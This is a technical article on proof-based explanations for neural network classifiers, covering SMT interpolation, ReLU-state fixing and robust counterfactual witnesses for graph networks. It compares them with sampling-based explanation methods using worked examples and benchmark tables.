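- B: the network's formulas hold, every feature is within its allowed range, and the predicted class is not c.

No input can satisfy both A and B, because the network assigns s to c. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together, proves this. Craig interpolation then uses the proof to construct a new formula, I, which contains only the variables that A and B share, namely the input features. A implies I, so the region that I describes contains s. I and B can't both hold, so the region contains no input that the network assigns to another class.

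### From a proof to a region

Labbaf and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three features between 0 and 4, two ReLU units and two classes:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)
- score of class 1 = h₁ − 4h₂
- score of class 2 = 4h₂ − h₁

At the point (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the scores are 5 and −5 and the network predicts class 1. The network can predict class 2 only if h₁ < 4h₂. Since h₁ is never negative, h₂ must then be positive, which requires x₂ − x₁ − x₃ > 0. At (1, 1, 3) this sum is −3, so the network can't predict class 2 there.

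The proof uses only the fact that the sample's sum isn't positive. The condition x₂ − x₁ − x₃ ≤ 0 is therefore an explanation, as is the same condition with any other threshold from −3 to 0. Strong interpolation algorithms produce thresholds close to the sample's own value, and weak ones produce thresholds at the other end of the range.

A different proof can lead to a different inequality. When h₂ is positive, h₁ < 4h₂ is equivalent to 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 4x₂, which the sample also violates, since 21 is not less than 4. The loosest explanation from this proof is 4x₂ ≤ 6x₁ + 5x₃, which describes the whole region of class 1.

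| Explanation | Share of all inputs | Share of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ − 3 | 32% | 35% |
| x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ − 1.5 | 59% | 65% |
| x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ | 83% | 91% |
| 4x₂ ≤ 6x₁ + 5x₃ | 91% | 100% |

All four are correct, but they differ greatly in size. A box contains fewer inputs than any of them. If we expand a box around (1, 1, 3) as far as possible along x₂, then x₁, then x₃, it stops at x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3 and contains 24 percent of all inputs.

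### Region size and running time

Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on two sets of medical records and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the averages for a weak interpolation algorithm. A feature counts as freed if the explanation no longer fixes it at the sample's exact value.

| Data | Features | Hidden units | Features freed | Inequalities | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
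| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 100% | 51 | 0.04 |
| Obesity | 15 | 10, 20 and 10 | 100% | 46 | 0.30 |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 100% | 209 | 10.4 |

The share of freed features is a poor measure of a region's size. All four explanations in the small example free every feature, though one region is almost three times as large as another. The strongest algorithm tested freed no features, so its region was just the original point.

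On the heart attack data, they also built boxes by relaxing one feature at a time. This freed 79 percent of the features and took about 40 solver calls and 0.53 seconds, compared with one call and 0.04 seconds for interpolation. But when they compared the two regions for the same patient, neither contained the other, and a box can reach further than the interpolated region along some features.

The interpolation method's running time stayed fairly stable as the researchers enlarged the digit images from 10 by 10 pixels to 50 by 50. VeriX, an earlier tool, makes one solver query per pixel, and its running time rose steeply. Extra layers were a bigger problem for interpolation than larger images, and slowed it more than they slowed VeriX.

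### Using the state of each hidden unit

Depth is costly because a proof may have to consider both states of every ReLU unit. In September 2026, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced this work by using the units' states at the sample. They tested three versions:

- Guiding makes the solver try each unit's state at the sample first. It changes only the order of the search.
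- Fixing keeps every unit in its state at the sample, which removes the case splits. The explanation must then include the conditions for those states, or it could be wrong elsewhere.
- The hybrid version finds a nearby input with a different label. It leaves free the units whose states differ between the two inputs and fixes the rest.

In the small example, fixing both units at (1, 1, 3) adds the conditions 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ to the explanation. Kolárik and colleagues prove that an explanation of the restricted network combined with such conditions is also correct for the original network.

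The experiments used networks with 50 units per layer, up to 14 hidden layers for images and up to eight for medical records. The 2025 version never finished within the time limit on networks with more than four layers. The new versions handled much deeper networks, and the hybrid was usually the fastest or second fastest. Fixing every unit was fastest on the medical data and on photographs of traffic signs, but sometimes ran out of time on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. VeriX was much slower on images and slightly faster on heart attack risk. With 200 units per layer, several methods timed out more often.

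Fixing every unit also gave the largest regions. On networks trained on heart attack data, with one to four layers, these regions contained every region found by guiding and 98 percent of those found by the hybrid. Kolárik and colleagues conclude that fixing every unit doesn't make explanations less general.

This result can also be read less favourably. The conditions that fix every unit are the ones that define a linear region in OpenBox, so the explanation can't extend beyond the sample's own linear region. If the guided regions all lie inside the explanation, they can't extend beyond that linear region either. This comparison used a strong interpolation algorithm, which stays near the sample, and weaker ones may reach further. But interpolation isn't needed when every unit is fixed. Simple algebra gives OpenBox's inequalities and one more for each rival class, which together describe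 all the points in the linear region that share the sample's label.

### Robust witnesses for graphs

For graphs, the natural guarantee concerns changes to edges. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains a node's label with a subgraph called a witness. A witness is counterfactual if the network assigns the node the same label from the witness alone and a different label when the witness's edges are removed from the graph. It is k-robust if both conditions still hold, for the same original label, whenever up to k edges outside the witness are added or deleted.

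Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms, the witness has five bonds and k is 3. Of the 435 pairs of atoms, 430 lie outside the witness, so the guarantee covers about 13 million altered graphs. Most of them are chemically impossible. RCExplainer's robustness scores, by contrast, come from random changes. Qiu and colleagues add that RCExplainer's explanations, taken on their own, may not preserve the label. Its same-side loss encourages them to preserve it but can't guarantee that they will.

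Checking whether a subgraph is a counterfactual witness takes two runs of the network per node. Checking that it is k-robust is NP-hard in general. CiteSeer, a citation network with 3,327 papers, has about 10¹¹⁶ possible sets of 20 changes. A polynomial-time check exists for networks that spread information by a form of PageRank, provided that the number of changes at each node is also limited. This check may reject some valid witnesses.

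The experiments used an ordinary graph convolutional network, to which the faster check doesn't apply. With k = 20 on CiteSeer, the explanations changed less than half as much as those of CF² and CF-GNNExplainer when the graph changed. The comparison left out RCExplainer. Removing the explanations produced a score of 0.79, but true witnesses for every node would score 1. The paper attributes the gap to nodes that have no witness smaller than the whole graph. Even counting only deletions, there are more than 10⁶⁰ sets of 20 edges, too many to check one by one. These results are therefore better evidence that the explanations are stable than that each one was proved correct.

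### Proved and sampled regions compared

The table compares proved regions for ordinary classifiers with the decision regions of the 2021 systems.

| | Sampled regions | Proved regions |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | none beyond a measured error rate | no point in the region has another label |
| Networks tested | VGG-19; graph networks with three convolution layers | fully connected networks with up to 14 hidden layers |
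| Inputs covered | at least 98% of new images, using 20 or 40 regions | no published count |
| What people read | heat maps and similar images, or a set of edges | inequalities, or pictures made from them |

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) measures how often explanations found by sampling fail a formal check. Each explanation is a set of pixels. If these pixels keep their values, the label should stay the same however the other pixels change within a given range. The table shows the average time and how many explanations passed for 100 images from each data set.

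| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (sampling) | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS (sampling) | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Bassan and colleagues (proof) | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Their method saves time by first attempting the proof on a smaller network, made by merging units that behave alike. A proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. Even so, the method took almost three hours per traffic sign on average.

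These results don't cover decision boundaries, and an explanation fails the check if it has a single exception, however rare. They still show that explanations supported by many samples can have exceptions almost every time. A decision region with a tolerance above zero would fail the same kind of check immediately, because it contains known exceptions.

Kolárik and colleagues' proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. A proof also does not establish whether the network's label is right.

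The head of a standard VGG-19 has 8,192 hidden units in two layers, while a network with 14 layers of 50 units has only 700. Both interpolation papers leave convolutional networks to future work. The sampled methods avoid the convolution layers by working in feature space. A proof could do the same, but it would then apply to feature maps instead of images.

The number of inputs the regions cover is harder to compare. Labbaf and colleagues write that an explanation often covers many data points at once, but they give no numbers. Regions confined to one linear region could cover very few inputs, the objection Lam and colleagues raised to OpenBox. Testing every data point against each published formula would show how many points each explanation covers, and would take little computation.

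Proved explanations can also be very hard to read. On the heart attack data, removing every unnecessary inequality reduced one type of explanation from 51 inequalities to about four, but increased the computation time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. The same step timed out on the obesity and MNIST data. Explanations from the 2026 method can be tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX.

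Plots can make these regions easier to understand. Labbaf and colleagues plot the region for two features, holding the rest at the patient's values. One plot shows high risk as age rises and blood pressure falls, but only for someone who matches the patient on every other feature. For images of digits, Kolárik and colleagues show how much the pixels can darken while the image stays in the region, which takes a few seconds to compute.

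The best argument for sampling is that it directly measures how often an explanation fails on real inputs, which is often what users care about. If a region's label is wrong for seven of 1,000 new images, the true error rate is below about 1.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that future images come from the same source. Sampling also works on networks of any size, and it doesn't count errors at points that correspond to no real photograph.

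Sampling can even find a better region than interpolation. In the small example, the OpenBox formula gives the exact class boundary, 4x₂ = 6x₁ + 5x₃, from any point where both units are active and x₂ > x₁ + x₃. Such points make up one-sixth of all inputs, so 50 random samples would almost certainly include one. The resulting region is defined by a single inequality and covers all of class 1, whereas interpolation may return a region a third of that size. But sampling alone wouldn't show that the region has no exceptions.

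Proof is the better choice when a single exception could be serious, for example if an attacker can search for one or if the inputs that matter are rare. A measured error rate of zero on ordinary images offers little protection against someone who looks for unusual ones. A proved region also doesn't depend on whether a candidate pool contains the right boundary. If the proof succeeds, no cat is inside a dog region, including kinds of cat missing from the data.

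The two approaches could be combined by having a solver search a sampled region, once it has been chosen, for a point with another label within the range of values that real feature maps take. If the solver finds one, the patent application's binary search could start from that point to find the missing boundary. If it finds none, the region is proved correct within that range. It would make sense to try this first on the heads of RCExplainer's graph classifiers, which are probably much smaller than VGG-19's.
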